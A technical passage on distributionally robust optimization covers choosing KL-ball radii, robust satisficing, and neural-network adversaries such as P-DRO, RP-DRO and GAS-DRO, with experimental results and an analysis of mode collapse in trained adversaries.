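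The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters most when the sample misses some categories. Suppose ten of the 100 categories each have a true probability of 0.1%. Each has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and at least one is absent 99% of the time. When any is absent, KL(truth‖P) is infinite, so no ball of the kind used in training contains the truth, whatever its radius. Van Parys and colleagues object to that ball because it can exclude many distributions that could have produced the data.

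When the data distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence, the adversary can move a total weight of up to 1 − exp(−ρ) to unseen categories. This is 0.2% at a radius of 0.0019, 6% at 0.062 and 50% at 0.69. The extra freedom is useful only if we know what the unseen categories are and what the model's loss on them would be. This is easy in an inventory problem with a list of possible demands, but not for images that nobody has collected.

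### Radii for a real change in population

A radius meant to protect against distribution shift has to match the size of the shift, whatever the sample size. The most direct way to choose it is to specify the change the model should withstand. For example, a radius of log(1/α) nats covers the case where any subgroup with at least a share α of the data becomes the whole population. For a 10% subgroup this is 2.3 nats, about 1,200 times the radius that covers one model's expected loss at n = 1,000.

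Past shifts can provide a less extreme figure. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the training data and 6%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 22% of patients at five other hospitals. Their divergences from the training data are 0.010, 0.002, 0.002, 0.012 and 0.062 nats, so a radius of 0.062 would have covered all five. If the next hospital's divergence is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, it has a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.062. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 past hospitals.

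Such estimates are usually positive even when there is no shift, because two samples from the same population rarely match exactly. Without a shift, the estimate averages about (K − 1)/2·(1/n + 1/m) for K categories and samples of sizes n and m. For 100 categories and two samples of 1,000, this is 0.099 nats, more than any of the five hospital shifts. Merging categories reduces the error, but it also hides any shift within the merged categories.

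The size of a shift also doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers a model's average loss. The hospital with a 6% minority is 0.010 nats away, but a model that does badly on the minority has a lower average loss there, so it needs no protection against that shift. A ball of radius 0.062 guards against the most harmful shift of that size, and most real shifts will be less harmful.

Adding a radius for sampling error to the radius for shift doesn't reliably cover both, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the sample, 12% of the population at the hospital that supplied it, and 36% at the next hospital. The divergence of the first hospital from the sample is 0.002 nats, and that of the next hospital from the first is 0.192, which add up to 0.194. But the divergence of the next hospital from the sample is 0.243, so a ball of radius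 0.194 around the sample would exclude it.

### Why average validation loss favours a small radius

Machine-learning practitioners usually choose a setting by training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. For a robustness radius, this tends to select a value near zero, because the held-out data normally come from the same population as the training data, and ordinary training already tries to minimise average loss on that population. In the two-model example, a large validation set with a 10% minority gives model A an average loss of 0.29 and model B 0.32. This method therefore selects a radius below 0.0016, at which training returns A. More validation data of the same kind only makes that choice more certain.

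Gotoh and colleagues work out how strong this tendency is in their paper on calibration, for smooth problems with a fixed penalty. Write β = 1/τ for the strength of the adversary. For small β, robustness changes the average loss on new data by approximately

a·β² + b·β/n,

where a is positive and b can have either sign. The first term is the cost of moving away from the model that is best on average. The second arises because robustness changes how much the trained model varies from sample to sample, which can help or hurt. If b is positive, the best β is zero. If b is negative, the best β is |b|/(2an), and the improvement is b²/(4an²). Since the radius is about β² times half the variance of the loss, the radius with the best average performance shrinks like 1/n². That is even faster than the 1/n of the confidence radii.

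The two experiments described earlier include both cases. The cancer classifier did best on average at β = 0.2, and the portfolio did best without robustness, even though 50 months of returns left a lot of uncertainty about the true distribution.

Validation can still work if the held-out data contain the kind of change that matters. With data from several hospitals, one can hold out each hospital in turn, train on the others with several radii, and compare the losses on the hospital left out. At a hospital with a 30% minority, this would favour model B, with a loss of 0.36 against 0.67. With only a few hospitals the comparison is noisy, and it covers only changes like those between the hospitals at hand. Another option is to score models on reweighted validation data, but then the choice of weights largely determines the radius. (When a neural network plays the adversary, stored copies of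 it can supply those weights.)

### Trading the mean against the variance

Gotoh and colleagues propose considering the variance of the loss as well as its mean. For small β, the variance falls in proportion to β, while the mean rises only in proportion to β². A little robustness therefore reduces the variance with very little increase in the mean loss, and the lower variance makes the model less sensitive to small shifts.

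Their procedure estimates both quantities with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the one at hand:

1. Draw n examples at random from the data, with replacement.
2. Train a robust model on them for each candidate β.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each model's loss on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and average the results. Add to the variance the amount by which the mean itself varied between repetitions.

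Plotting the mean against the variance for all values of β gives a curve, the robust mean-variance frontier. The user picks a point on it, typically one where the variance has dropped a lot and the mean has barely changed. For the cancer classifier, β = 0.4 performed about as well on average as ordinary training and had almost 40% less variance. Choosing β by validation on the mean alone would have given 0.2. In the two-model example, moving from A to B raises the mean loss by 10% and cuts its variance by 99%.

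In a simulated stock-ordering problem with sample sizes of 10, 30 and 50, the shape of the bootstrap frontier came closer to that of the real out-of-sample frontier as the sample grew. The choice depends on the shape because scaling both axes leaves the trade-off unchanged. But the user must still decide how much average performance to give up, and computing the frontier requires many training runs. Ten values of β and 25 resamples require 250 runs, which is easy for a logistic regression but impractical for a large network.

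Gotoh and colleagues also criticise the habit of fixing a 90%, 95% or 99% confidence level without regard to the data or the objective. They see no reason why solutions chosen this way should perform well on new data, and in their portfolio example these solutions lay at the conservative end of the frontier.

### Starting from an acceptable loss

In robust satisficing, the user sets a target T, the highest acceptable expected loss, instead of a radius. The method then looks for the model that stays within the target over the largest possible ball, and the radius of that ball is part of the result. This suits people who know what loss they can tolerate but have little intuition for a radius measured in nats.

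For models A and B, the largest radius that keeps the worst-case loss within the target is as follows.

| Target T | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00015 | Misses the target even without shift | A |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.092 | B |
| 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.51 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.053 | Unlimited | B |

The choice switches from A to B at a target of about 0.324, which is 12% above the lowest ordinary average. B can meet a target of 0.50 under any reweighting, because its loss is at most 0.5 on every example. Neither model can meet a target below 0.29.

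For a fixed model, the dual formula gives the largest radius directly:

ρ(T) = max over β ≥ 0 of { βT − log E_P[exp(βℓ)] }.

The radius ρ(T) is the exponent in Chernoff's bound, which limits the probability that an average is unusually high. If m new examples come independently from P, their average loss reaches T with probability at most exp(−m·ρ(T)). At a target of 0.40 and with 100 new patients, the bound is 20% for model A (the actual probability is about 4%) and less than 10⁻²² for model B. A large radius therefore also means that the average loss is unlikely to exceed the target by chance if the population hasn't changed.

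A variant replaces the hard radius with a penalty. It minimises τ over models, subject to τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] ≤ T, where T is the target loss. By the variational formula, the expected loss under any shift Q is then at most T + τ·KL(Q‖P). At a target of 0.40, the smallest τ is 1.92 for model A and 0.046 for model B, so B's expected loss can exceed the target by at most 0.046 per nat of shift. The bound applies to shifts of every size, though it loosens as the shift grows.

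Choosing the target still requires judgement, and the result can be sensitive to that choice. In the example, raising T from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the model and multiplies the radius by about 600. The calculation also assumes that training losses are representative of losses on new data. A network that has memorised its training data has tiny losses on all of it, so it can appear to meet almost any target over a ball of unlimited radius. Computing the radius on held-out examples avoids this problem.

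## Adversaries that are neural networks

The adversary has so far been a formula that computes each training example's weight from its loss alone. A neglected group and mislabelled examples therefore get the same weights if their losses are the same. Since 2021, researchers have also tried using a second neural network as the adversary. It trains alongside the model and computes each example's weight from the example itself. P-DRO and RP-DRO, the earliest methods below, keep the KL(Q‖P) limit and reweight real data. GAS-DRO, from 2026, limits KL(P‖Q) instead and trains the model on generated data.

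### Why restrict the adversary

Suppose a data set has 1,000 examples. The model's loss is 2 on each of 25 minority examples, 3 on each of 25 mislabelled majority examples, and 0.1 on each of the other 950. The table shows the weights that two adversaries choose at τ = 1. One can weight every example separately, so it uses exponential tilting. The other must give all members of a group the same weight.

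| Examples | Share under P | Separate weights | One weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2.5% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| Majority, wrong label | 2.5% | 28.9% | 2.2% |
| Majority, right label | 95% | 60.5% | 84.1% |

Exponential tilting puts most of its extra weight on mislabelled examples, which a good model shouldn't fit. The restricted adversary can't single them out, so it raises the weight of the minority instead. A neural network of limited size faces a looser version of this restriction. It can easily learn to raise the weight of every review that begins with a certain word, but it would have to memorise 25 unrelated reviews to raise theirs.

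The restriction also weakens the guarantee. The restricted adversary reaches an expected loss of 0.43, compared with 1.14 for tilting. A trained adversary inside a ball gives only a lower bound on the worst case over that ball, so a model with a low loss against it may still have a high loss under another distribution in the ball. Training against it doesn't protect a group that the network can't recognise. Using a much larger network doesn't fully solve this, because one that could memorise the data could also reproduce the exact tilt, including the weight it puts on mislabelled examples.

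### P-DRO: a generative model as the adversary

Parametric DRO, or P-DRO, comes from *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig. Its adversary is a generative model Q_ψ, with parameters ψ, that assigns a probability to any example together with its label. The intended objective is

min over θ of [ max over ψ with KL(Q_ψ‖P) ≤ ρ of E_{Q_ψ}[ℓ(θ, z)] ].

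The experiments were on text, so the adversary was a language model, a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design. The researchers trained it first on general text and then on the task's own data, with each sentence preceded by a special token for its label. The result, Q₀, approximates P and is the adversary's starting point. Here P must be the unknown distribution behind the data, because a language model gives some probability to sentences outside the data set, so its KL divergence from the data set itself would be infinite.

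Solving this problem directly is unstable, and P-DRO replaces several parts of it with approximations.

P-DRO trains the model on real examples, because samples generated by the adversary Q_ψ could be nonsense. It multiplies each example's loss by an importance weight, Q_ψ(z)/Q₀(z), which it uses in place of the unknown ratio Q_ψ(z)/P(z). If a review has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ under Q₀ and e⁻³⁸ under Q_ψ, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4. At the start, Q_ψ equals Q₀, so every weight is 1 and the first step is ordinary training.

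A penalty with a fixed coefficient τ replaces the KL limit, because projecting a large network back onto a KL ball is itself hard. By the identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the penalised objective equals a constant minus τ·KL(Q_ψ‖Q_τ), where Q_τ is the exponentially tilted distribution. (P-DRO gets this form by treating P/Q₀ as constant.) Maximising this objective therefore brings Q_ψ as close to Q_τ in KL divergence as the adversary's architecture allows.

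Minimising KL(Q_ψ‖Q_τ) requires samples from the adversary, which give very noisy gradients, and the density of P, which nobody knows. P-DRO therefore swaps the arguments in this fitting step and minimises KL(Q_τ‖Q_ψ). That is the same as maximising

(1/Z) · E_P[exp(ℓ/τ) · log Q_ψ(z)], where Z = E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

This is standard language-model training on real examples, except that examples with higher loss get more weight. If the adversary can match Q_τ exactly, both orders have the same solution. Otherwise the solutions can differ, including in which parts of the target the adversary misses. The paper calls the swap "a rather crude approximation".

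P-DRO estimates Z with a running normaliser over the last k batches, where k is usually 5 or 10. Within a batch, an error in Z changes the size of the adversary's step but not its direction.

```
P-DRO: choose τ, a window k and step sizes a and b
fit Q_0 to the training data, then set Q_ψ = Q_0
repeat:
    draw m training examples and compute their losses ℓ_i
    r_i = Q_ψ(z_i) / Q_0(z_i)
    Z = average of exp(ℓ/τ) over the last k batches
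    θ ← θ − a · (1/m) Σ_i r_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)
    ψ ← ψ + b · (1/m) Σ_i (exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Z) ∇log Q_ψ(z_i)
```

A small experiment tested how much these changes matter. It used 10,000 points in the plane from two domains, one with 50 times as many points as the other. The boundary between the two classes differed between the domains, so a logistic regression could not fit both. The adversary was a normal distribution with a fixed width, so only its centre could change. Robust accuracy means accuracy on the worse of the two domains.

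| Training method | Average accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% ± 0.1 | 49.8% ± 0.1 |
| Adversary with no constraint | 50.0% ± 0.1 | 49.9% ± 0.1 |
| Adversary with a KL constraint | 76.6% ± 9.9 | 58.4% ± 9.3 |
| Relaxed objective with swapped KL | 77.0% ± 0.4 | 64.3% ± 1.3 |

Without a constraint, training diverged and the classifier did no better than chance. The KL constraint, which here only limits how far the centre can move, prevented this in many runs, but results still varied widely between runs. The relaxed objective cut the standard deviation of robust accuracy to a seventh. It changed both the penalty and the order of the arguments in the KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The last two rows also each report the best of four settings.

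### Choosing a model with stored adversaries

The main test of P-DRO was BiasedSST, a modified version of a standard set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers put "so," in front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier that relies only on this word is right 95% of the time but wrong on every positive review that has it and every negative review that lacks it. Each of these two groups makes up about 2.5% of the data.

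Average validation accuracy is useless for choosing a model here, because models that use this shortcut score well on it. When the researchers stopped training based on it, robust accuracy was 0%. P-DRO instead tests models against its past adversaries. After each epoch (a pass through the training data), it stores the weights that the current adversary gives to the validation examples. It scores a model by its highest weighted validation loss over all the stored adversaries, including the starting one, and keeps the model with the lowest score. Researchers can also use this score to compare runs with different settings, if they test each model against the adversaries from both runs.

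A fixed penalty does not cap the KL divergence, so some stored adversaries may be too extreme to be useful tests. P-DRO rejects any adversary whose estimated KL(Q_ψ‖P) on the validation data exceeds log 10, the divergence that results from moving all the weight onto a tenth of the data. An adversary within this limit can still raise a group from 2.5% to about 77% of the weight.

| How the researchers chose when to stop | Robust accuracy on validation data |
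|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.0% |
| Stored adversaries, no KL limit | 25.2% ± 13.0 |
| Stored adversaries, limit of log 10 | 31.3% ± 10.1 |
| Labels for the true groups | 51.0% ± 5.0 |

Stored adversaries recovered about 60% of what group labels would have achieved. The KL limit seems to help, although the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Thresholds from log 5 to log 20 worked about equally well. A version that needs less computation, because it keeps only the best model so far, did just as well at 32.2%.

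The scores can reveal a failure only if some adversary found it during training. If no adversary ever raised the weight of a neglected group, a model can do very badly on that group and still score well. The divergence estimate is also flawed, because it averages r·log r over real examples, with r = Q_ψ/Q₀, and nothing forces these ratios to average to one. If an adversary moved half its probability to sentences outside the data and halved every real example's probability, the estimate would be −0.35 nats, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. This adversary would pass the threshold, but it would be a weak test because it halves every loss.

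### How well P-DRO worked

The comparison on BiasedSST included a KL ball with weights from the exact formula. It also included a method that trains on the true group labels, which shows what is possible when the groups are known.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% ± 1.0 | 95.1% |
| KL ball with exact weights | 28.1% ± 2.2 | 92.5% |
| P-DRO | 35.0% ± 9.4 | 84.2% |
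| P-DRO with a smaller adversary | 43.7% ± 4.9 | 86.6% |
| Training on known groups | 67.7% ± 3.0 | 77.9% |

P-DRO leads the KL ball by about 7 points, which is less than P-DRO's standard deviation over five runs, and its average accuracy is 8 points lower. The KL ball was also at a disadvantage because the researchers computed its weights separately in batches of about 64 reviews and tried only radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 nats. The largest radius was beyond saturation for a batch of that size, so each step used only the hardest review in the batch, and they tried nothing between 1 and 10.

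The smaller adversary was a one-layer LSTM, an older kind of language model. It modelled the reviews much less accurately than the transformer did, with a perplexity of 227 compared with 50 (lower is better), but the classifier trained against it was more robust. This fits the argument for limited capacity, although the two experiments also chose their settings from different lists.

The temperature τ had little effect on robust accuracy. At the main setting, τ = 0.01, an extra 0.1 of loss multiplies an example's target weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The target Q_τ is then often close to a single example, and the adversary probably never gets near it. Changing τ from 0.1 to 0.001 moved robust accuracy only from 50.0% to 50.9% when group labels determined the stopping point. The adversary's learning rate mattered more. Robust accuracy was 45.1% at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 50.4% at 10⁻⁴ and 38.7% at 10⁻³.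 In practice, the speed of the adversary's training limited it more than the penalty did.

P-DRO also did well at detecting abusive tweets, where the groups combined the label with the author's dialect of English. On a set of 25,000 tweets, robust accuracy was 53.2% with ordinary training, 54.1% with the KL ball and 69.1% with P-DRO. On a larger set, FDCL18, the figures were 19.6%, 17.5% and 30.3% in the same order, but part of P-DRO's lead there came from model selection. When group labels on the validation data were used to select models, the KL ball rose to 43.1% and P-DRO to 47.6%, which shrank the gap from about 13 points to 4.5.

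### RP-DRO: learning the weights directly

P-DRO trains a whole language model but uses it only to compute a ratio of two probabilities. In follow-up work, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, removed the generator and trained a network to produce the ratio itself. They call the method ratio-based P-DRO, or RP-DRO. The network f_ψ takes an example with its label and returns one number, so it can have the same architecture as the classifier. In a batch of m examples the weights are

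q_i = exp(f_ψ(z_i)) / Σ_j exp(f_ψ(z_j)),

and the classifier minimises, while the adversary maximises,

Σ_i q_i·ℓ_i − τ·Σ_i q_i·log q_i.

The second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights, apart from the constant log m. If f_ψ could take any value on each example, the adversary's best choice would be ℓ/τ plus a constant, which gives exponential tilting. RP-DRO's adversary is therefore a network that approximates ℓ/τ from each example's content, and it smooths out differences in loss that it can't predict from that content.

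The weights in each batch add up to one, so the method needs neither a running normaliser nor the approximation Q₀. Small batches weaken the adversary, as they do with exact weights, but the effect on BiasedSST was modest. Robust accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4, 41.7% with 16 and 44.2% with 64. Apart from the usual training settings, τ is the only number to tune.

The next table gives robust accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training data.

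| Data set | Ordinary training | KL ball, exact weights | RP-DRO | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | 2.2% (95.1%) | 28.1% (92.5%) | 50.7% (86.6%) | 67.7% (77.9%) |
| FDCL18 | 19.6% (81.6%) | 17.5% (81.2%) | 53.5% (76.6%) | 55.2% (72.4%) |
| Waterbirds | 68.3% (89.2%) | 72.2% (90.5%) | 73.5% (90.2%) | 85.6% (89.1%) |
| CelebA | 40.3% (95.9%) | 43.3% (95.7%) | 55.8% (93.1%) | 89.2% (92.6%) |

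RP-DRO beat P-DRO on both text tasks, and on FDCL18 it nearly matched training on known groups. RP-DRO's image results were weaker. On Waterbirds its lead over the KL ball was well within the variation between runs, and on CelebA it was 33 points below training on known groups. P-DRO has no image results because generative models that give exact probabilities for images were too slow.

Michel and colleagues also looked at which reviews the adversary weighted most heavily after one epoch on BiasedSST. Positive reviews that began with "so," made up about 9% of the tenth of validation reviews with the highest loss, and 26% of the tenth with the highest RP-DRO weights. Such reviews make up about 2.5% of the data, so the adversary's top tenth must have contained nearly all of them, while the highest-loss tenth contained little more than a third. The remaining high-loss reviews seemed hard for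 other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. This comparison, which a label-noise experiment supports, is the most direct evidence that a trained adversary picks out patterns.

### When more adversary training makes the model worse

In a two-domain task like the one above, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take several gradient steps for each step of the classifier. Robust accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell more for larger adversaries, even though the largest had only four hidden units. If the adversary's purpose is to approximate the worst case, training it for longer should have helped.

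They suggest that extra steps bring the adversary closer to the exact reweighting, which puts too much weight on difficult or noisy examples, but another of their results suggests a different cause. When both players are linear, the game is convex in the classifier's parameters and concave in the adversary's, so the number of adversary steps per classifier step should not change the solution. With one step each, the classifier consistently reached equal accuracy on both domains, but with 100 adversary steps per classifier step, training failed to converge. One plausible reason is that a fully trained adversary can shift its weight from one domain to the other after a small change in the classifier, so the classifier keeps switching between improving one domain and improving the other.

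The theory of such games is still limited. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that gradient training converges for some games between two networks with one hidden layer each, if the players take turns and the game is convex-concave in the networks' outputs. It also notes that simultaneous steps can diverge in such games. The proof requires the width of the hidden layers to grow with the cube of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples with 300 input features, that means millions of hidden units, ignoring constants. RP-DRO's networks are far from meeting these conditions, so its success with simultaneous steps has been shown only by experiment.

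When the weights are exact, the losses and τ determine the adversary completely. A trained adversary's strength also depends on the network's size, its learning rate and the number of steps, so the same penalty or radius can produce a weak or a strong adversary.

### GAS-DRO: a diffusion model that can produce new inputs

P-DRO and RP-DRO only reweight the training data, so neither can prepare a model for kinds of input missing from that data. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) similarly argues that worst-case distributions restricted to the training points generalise poorly to new data. Wen and Yang (2026) introduce GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set) in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*. Its adversary generates new examples, and the model trains on them.

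The adversary is usually a diffusion model. To train one, a program adds random noise to real examples in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an example, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Its reconstruction loss J(ψ) is a weighted average of its squared errors in predicting the noise on real data. GAS-DRO allows every setting of the network's parameters that keeps this loss within a budget ε:

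min over θ of [ max over ψ with J(ψ) ≤ ε of E_{Q_ψ}[ℓ(θ, z)] ].

The budget is connected to KL because the reconstruction loss bounds how improbable real data are under the generator. Wen and Yang prove that

KL(P‖Q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C.

R measures how far fully noised data are from pure noise, and a good design makes it almost zero. C doesn't depend on ψ, but it includes minus the entropy of P, which is generally unknown, so the budget doesn't give a radius in nats. Lowering ε by 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.01, but the bound's value remains unknown. The bound also requires P to have a density, so it applies to the distribution behind the data, not to the finite data set.

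This KL has P first, so it can stay finite when the generator produces new inputs.

Training alternates between the adversary and the model. The adversary maximises the expected loss minus a multiplier times J(ψ), and dual ascent adjusts the multiplier to keep J near the budget. The generator can't just follow the gradient of each sample's loss, so Wen and Yang use proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. It makes the generator more likely to repeat samples on which the model had a high loss, and it clips the objective to limit the incentive for large changes in their probability. The adversary then generates a data set, and the model trains on it. Their convergence proof assumes that every inner step solves the penalised problem exactly, which training a diffusion model doesn't do.

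### GAS-DRO's forecasting results

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per unit of energy generated). All methods trained the same small network on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets came from California in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Average squared error | Error on the worst test set |
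|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no DRO | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball with exact weights | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

In the fourth row, adding ordinary samples from a diffusion model, with no adversary, cut the average error by 40% compared with ordinary training. That was slightly better than the KL ball and almost as good as P-DRO. With only 438 training sequences, much of the benefit of a generator may come from more varied data. GAS-DRO's error is a further 40% lower, which is better evidence that the adversary helps.

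Average performance was best at a budget of about 0.015. A smaller budget kept the generated data too close to the Californian data, while a larger one produced sequences unlike any in the test sets. As with a radius, finding the best budget requires validation data that contain a shift, here from other places or years. The value also doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a digit-recognition experiment, where the reconstruction loss was on a different scale, the chosen budget was 65.

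That experiment trained a very small classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and tested it on clean and corrupted digits from MNIST and a US Postal Service collection. Average accuracy was 71.5% for GAS-DRO, 65.3% for the KL ball and 62.0% for ordinary training. The KL ball was best on clean MNIST digits, which involved no distribution shift, at 86.9% to GAS-DRO's 85.3%.

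GAS-DRO did better with a larger generator, whereas P-DRO had done better with a smaller one. Halving the width of GAS-DRO's diffusion network raised the average forecasting error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the error on the worst test set from 0.0509 to 0.0608. The difference makes sense because P-DRO's adversary only weights real examples, so a poor generator does limited damage, while GAS-DRO's model learns from whatever its generator produces. Replacing the diffusion network with a variational autoencoder, which needs less compute, gave an average error of 0.0168 and the lowest worst-set error, 0.0463.

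The extra protection takes a lot of computation. GAS-DRO took 1,897 seconds to train with a diffusion model and 494 with the autoencoder, and P-DRO took 1,799. Training with the KL ball took 149 seconds, and ordinary training took 143. After training, all the forecasters run equally fast.

### What a limit on KL(P‖Q) leaves open

KL(P‖Q), the order that allows new inputs, does very little to keep them realistic. At a radius ρ, the adversary can move up to 1 − exp(−ρ) of its weight to places where P has none, so moving 10% requires a radius of only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats. The divergence is the same whether the new examples are slightly unusual or physically impossible, because it is an average over P, which never produces them. Their effect on the loss can differ greatly, though. If a forecaster has an average error of 0.0163 on P and an error of 1 on the new examples, moving 10% of the weight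 multiplies its expected error by seven, to about 0.115. If its error on them is 100, the expected error is about 10. If the loss is unbounded where P has no weight, the worst-case expected loss over a ball of KL(P‖Q) is unbounded at any positive radius.

GAS-DRO can still produce useful data because its adversary has other restrictions. The generator starts from a network trained on real data, and Wen and Yang adjust only the last 15 of its 500 denoising steps. The limit on reconstruction loss may also exclude some distributions that a limit on KL(P‖Q) would allow. But the reconstruction loss uses only real examples with added noise, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the generated examples are plausible.

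Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, raise a related objection for decisions that depend on a context, such as how much stock to order given today's conditions. A reconstruction loss averaged over all contexts need not control the distribution in the context where the decision is made. By the chain rule for KL, if the contexts keep their frequencies, the total KL(P‖Q) is the average of the divergences within each context. A context that makes up 1% of the data can therefore have a divergence of 10.5 nats while adding only 0.105 to the total. At 10.5 nats, the adversary can move more than 99.99% of that context's weight to outcomes that never occur there.

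Several newer methods limit the adversary with transport distances, which grow as examples move further. In *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026), the adversary is a map that shifts samples from P to new positions and is penalised for the distance. Zhang and colleagues keep a generator as the adversary but limit its Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance, from the original generator in the current context. If transport is measured by squared distance and there is little smoothing, moving 10% of the weight to a distant point gives a divergence of about 0.1 times the squared distance. That is about 10 for a move of 10 units and about 1,000 for a move of 100 units, while KL(P‖Q) is 0.105 nats for both.

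The method needs only samples from the original generator, so it works with models that give no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that the radius limits how much the expected loss can rise, provided the loss changes at a bounded rate as the outcome changes. Compared with decisions based on the original generator, their method reduced regret (the extra loss relative to the best decision) by 60% in rare contexts of an inventory problem and halved collisions in a navigation task. The proof covers every generator within the radius, but the adversary is a neural network trained by gradient steps, which may not find the most harmful one.

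## Why trained adversaries lose modes, and how far a KL limit helps

A neural adversary can put nearly all its weight on one kind of example for two reasons. The exact optimum, the tilted distribution Q_τ, may itself be concentrated, or Q_τ may be broad and the trained network may miss part of it. Researchers call both mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one kind of hard example.

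Suppose two groups each make up 5% of the data, and the model has a loss of 2 on both and 0 on everything else. At τ = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives each group 43% of the weight, so an adversary that finds only one has missed half of the high-loss data. If the second group's loss is instead 1 and τ is 0.1, the tilted distribution gives the first group more than 99.99% of the weight, and an adversary that ignores the second group matches that distribution almost exactly. A larger network or longer training may help the adversary cover both groups in the first case, but in the second case that would require a different objective.

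Entropy alone can't distinguish lost modes from justified concentration on hard examples. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy also falls when a language model stops giving wrong answers, even if its right answers stay just as varied. Similarly, an adversary that moves from 100 equally weighted examples to the ten hardest loses 2.3 nats of entropy, even if it weights those ten equally. If the adversary only reweights data, a better check is to compute the exact tilted weights on the same examples and compare each group's total weight with its total under the adversary.

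Most recent work on this problem concerns language models trained to maximise a reward while a KL penalty keeps them close to a base model. The mathematics is the same, with the reward in place of the loss, the base model in place of P and the trained model in place of the adversary. But people usually want a language model to give varied good answers, whereas an adversary is meant to find the worst case, and a concentrated worst case isn't an error in itself.

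### A penalised adversary is a fit to the tilted distribution

Recall the identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula:

E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q‖P) = τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] − τ·KL(Q‖Q_τ).

Only the last term on the right depends on Q, so maximising the expected loss minus τ·KL(Q‖P) is the same as minimising KL(Q‖Q_τ). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this also holds when Q must come from a limited set, such as the distributions that one network can represent.

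The shortfall in penalised loss from missing a peak, τ·KL(Q‖Q_τ), is small. If Q_τ has k equal, well-separated peaks and Q matches only one of them, KL(Q‖Q_τ) is log k. At τ = 0.1, an adversary that finds one peak out of ten therefore loses only 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. *TMPO* (2026), on training image generators, slightly exaggerates when it describes this kind of collapse as free of any penalty.

### Fitting one peak or both

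Suppose Q_τ has two equal peaks along some feature of the data, each a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. The adversary can only be a single normal distribution, so it can't match both. It could cover one peak or stretch across the two.

| Adversary | KL(Q‖Q_τ) | KL(Q_τ‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| On one peak: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Across both: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

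Minimising KL(Q‖Q_τ) is mode-seeking, meaning it favours one peak. This divergence is an average under Q, so places where Q has no weight add nothing to it, while weight in the gap between the peaks adds a lot. Minimising KL(Q_τ‖Q) is mode-covering. It favours the broad distribution, because the average is now under Q_τ and Q must give reasonable probability to everything likely under Q_τ. But the broad distribution puts about 25% of its weight between −1 and 1, where Q_τ has only about 2%, so an adversary like this puts much of its weight on examples that aren't hard.

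The covering effect is also weaker for small peaks. Let a region have share a under Q_τ and share b under Q. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the lower bound

KL(Q_τ‖Q) ≥ a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which goes to infinity as b goes to zero. But it does so slowly. If Q gives a region 0.01% of the weight, the bound is 3.9 nats when the region's share under Q_τ is 50%, and only 0.036 nats when it is 1%. A small error in the rest of the fit can matter more than a rare group.

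All this depends on the adversary being too simple to match its target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) fitted two-peaked targets using both orders of KL. When the fitted distribution was normal, one order settled on a single peak and the other covered both, as usual. Both orders recovered both peaks when each outcome had its own adjustable probability. A large network is closer to this second case, so the order of the arguments may matter less for it than textbooks suggest.

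### Positive probability is not diversity

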